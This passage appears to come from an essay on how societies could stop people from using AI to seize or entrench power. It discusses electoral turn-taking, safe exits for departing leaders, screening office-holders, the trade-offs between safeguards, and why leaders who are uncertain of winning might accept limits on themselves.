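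People can also share control by taking turns. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski explains why the losers of an election might accept the result peacefully. They compare what they could expect from a rebellion with what they have now plus their chance of winning later. If a party has an even chance at each of the next ten elections, it can expect to govern for five terms. If the winners use AI to cut that chance to 5%, the losing party can expect only half a term, and rebellion becomes more attractive. Taking turns could suit people who enjoy power as well as those who want it for a cause, but only if whoever is in office can't make their hold on it permanent.

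Leaders who fear what will happen to them after they leave office need a safe way out. The SSRC essay suggests that it may have been worth letting Soviet officials take state property as they left, if a peaceful end to the Soviet Union required it. In a world where everyone is rich, money would no longer persuade anyone to leave. Former leaders would need safety, respect and perhaps another useful job. Such an offer should cover those who leave when their term ends, but not those who try to seize power and fail. Otherwise it would remove the deterrent against seizing power, just as guaranteeing everyone's wealth would.

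Choosing office-holders carefully might help as well. Suessenbach and colleagues found that wanting to lead a group differs from wanting to coerce its members, so selection committees could look for the first and avoid the second. But candidates can lie on a questionnaire, and 80,000 Hours warns in its profile that people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, which they would presumably also hide. Removing opportunities to seize power may be more effective. Forethought thinks that many people would take power only if they happened to be able to do so easily. If that is right, safeguards could prevent most attempts, even though a determined leader could eventually dismantle them.

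Some measures that reduce one danger increase another. The 80,000 Hours profile notes that closer government supervision of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power but may make it easier for a president. Public warnings could lead people to compete for power if everyone concluded that everyone else was about to try to seize it. Spreading powerful AI widely would leave no single ruler in charge, but more people could then use it to make biological weapons.

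Most of this would work only if powerful people accepted limits on themselves. Forethought argues that they have good reason to, as long as nobody knows who will be able to take over. Suppose ten leaders each have a one-in-ten chance of winning complete control. On average, that chance is worth a tenth of *B*, the same as having a tenth of the control for certain. Love of power alone gives them no reason to prefer fighting for control over sharing it, and the damage a fight would do gives them a reason to avoid one. A leader who has pulled clearly ahead has much less reason to agree to limits.
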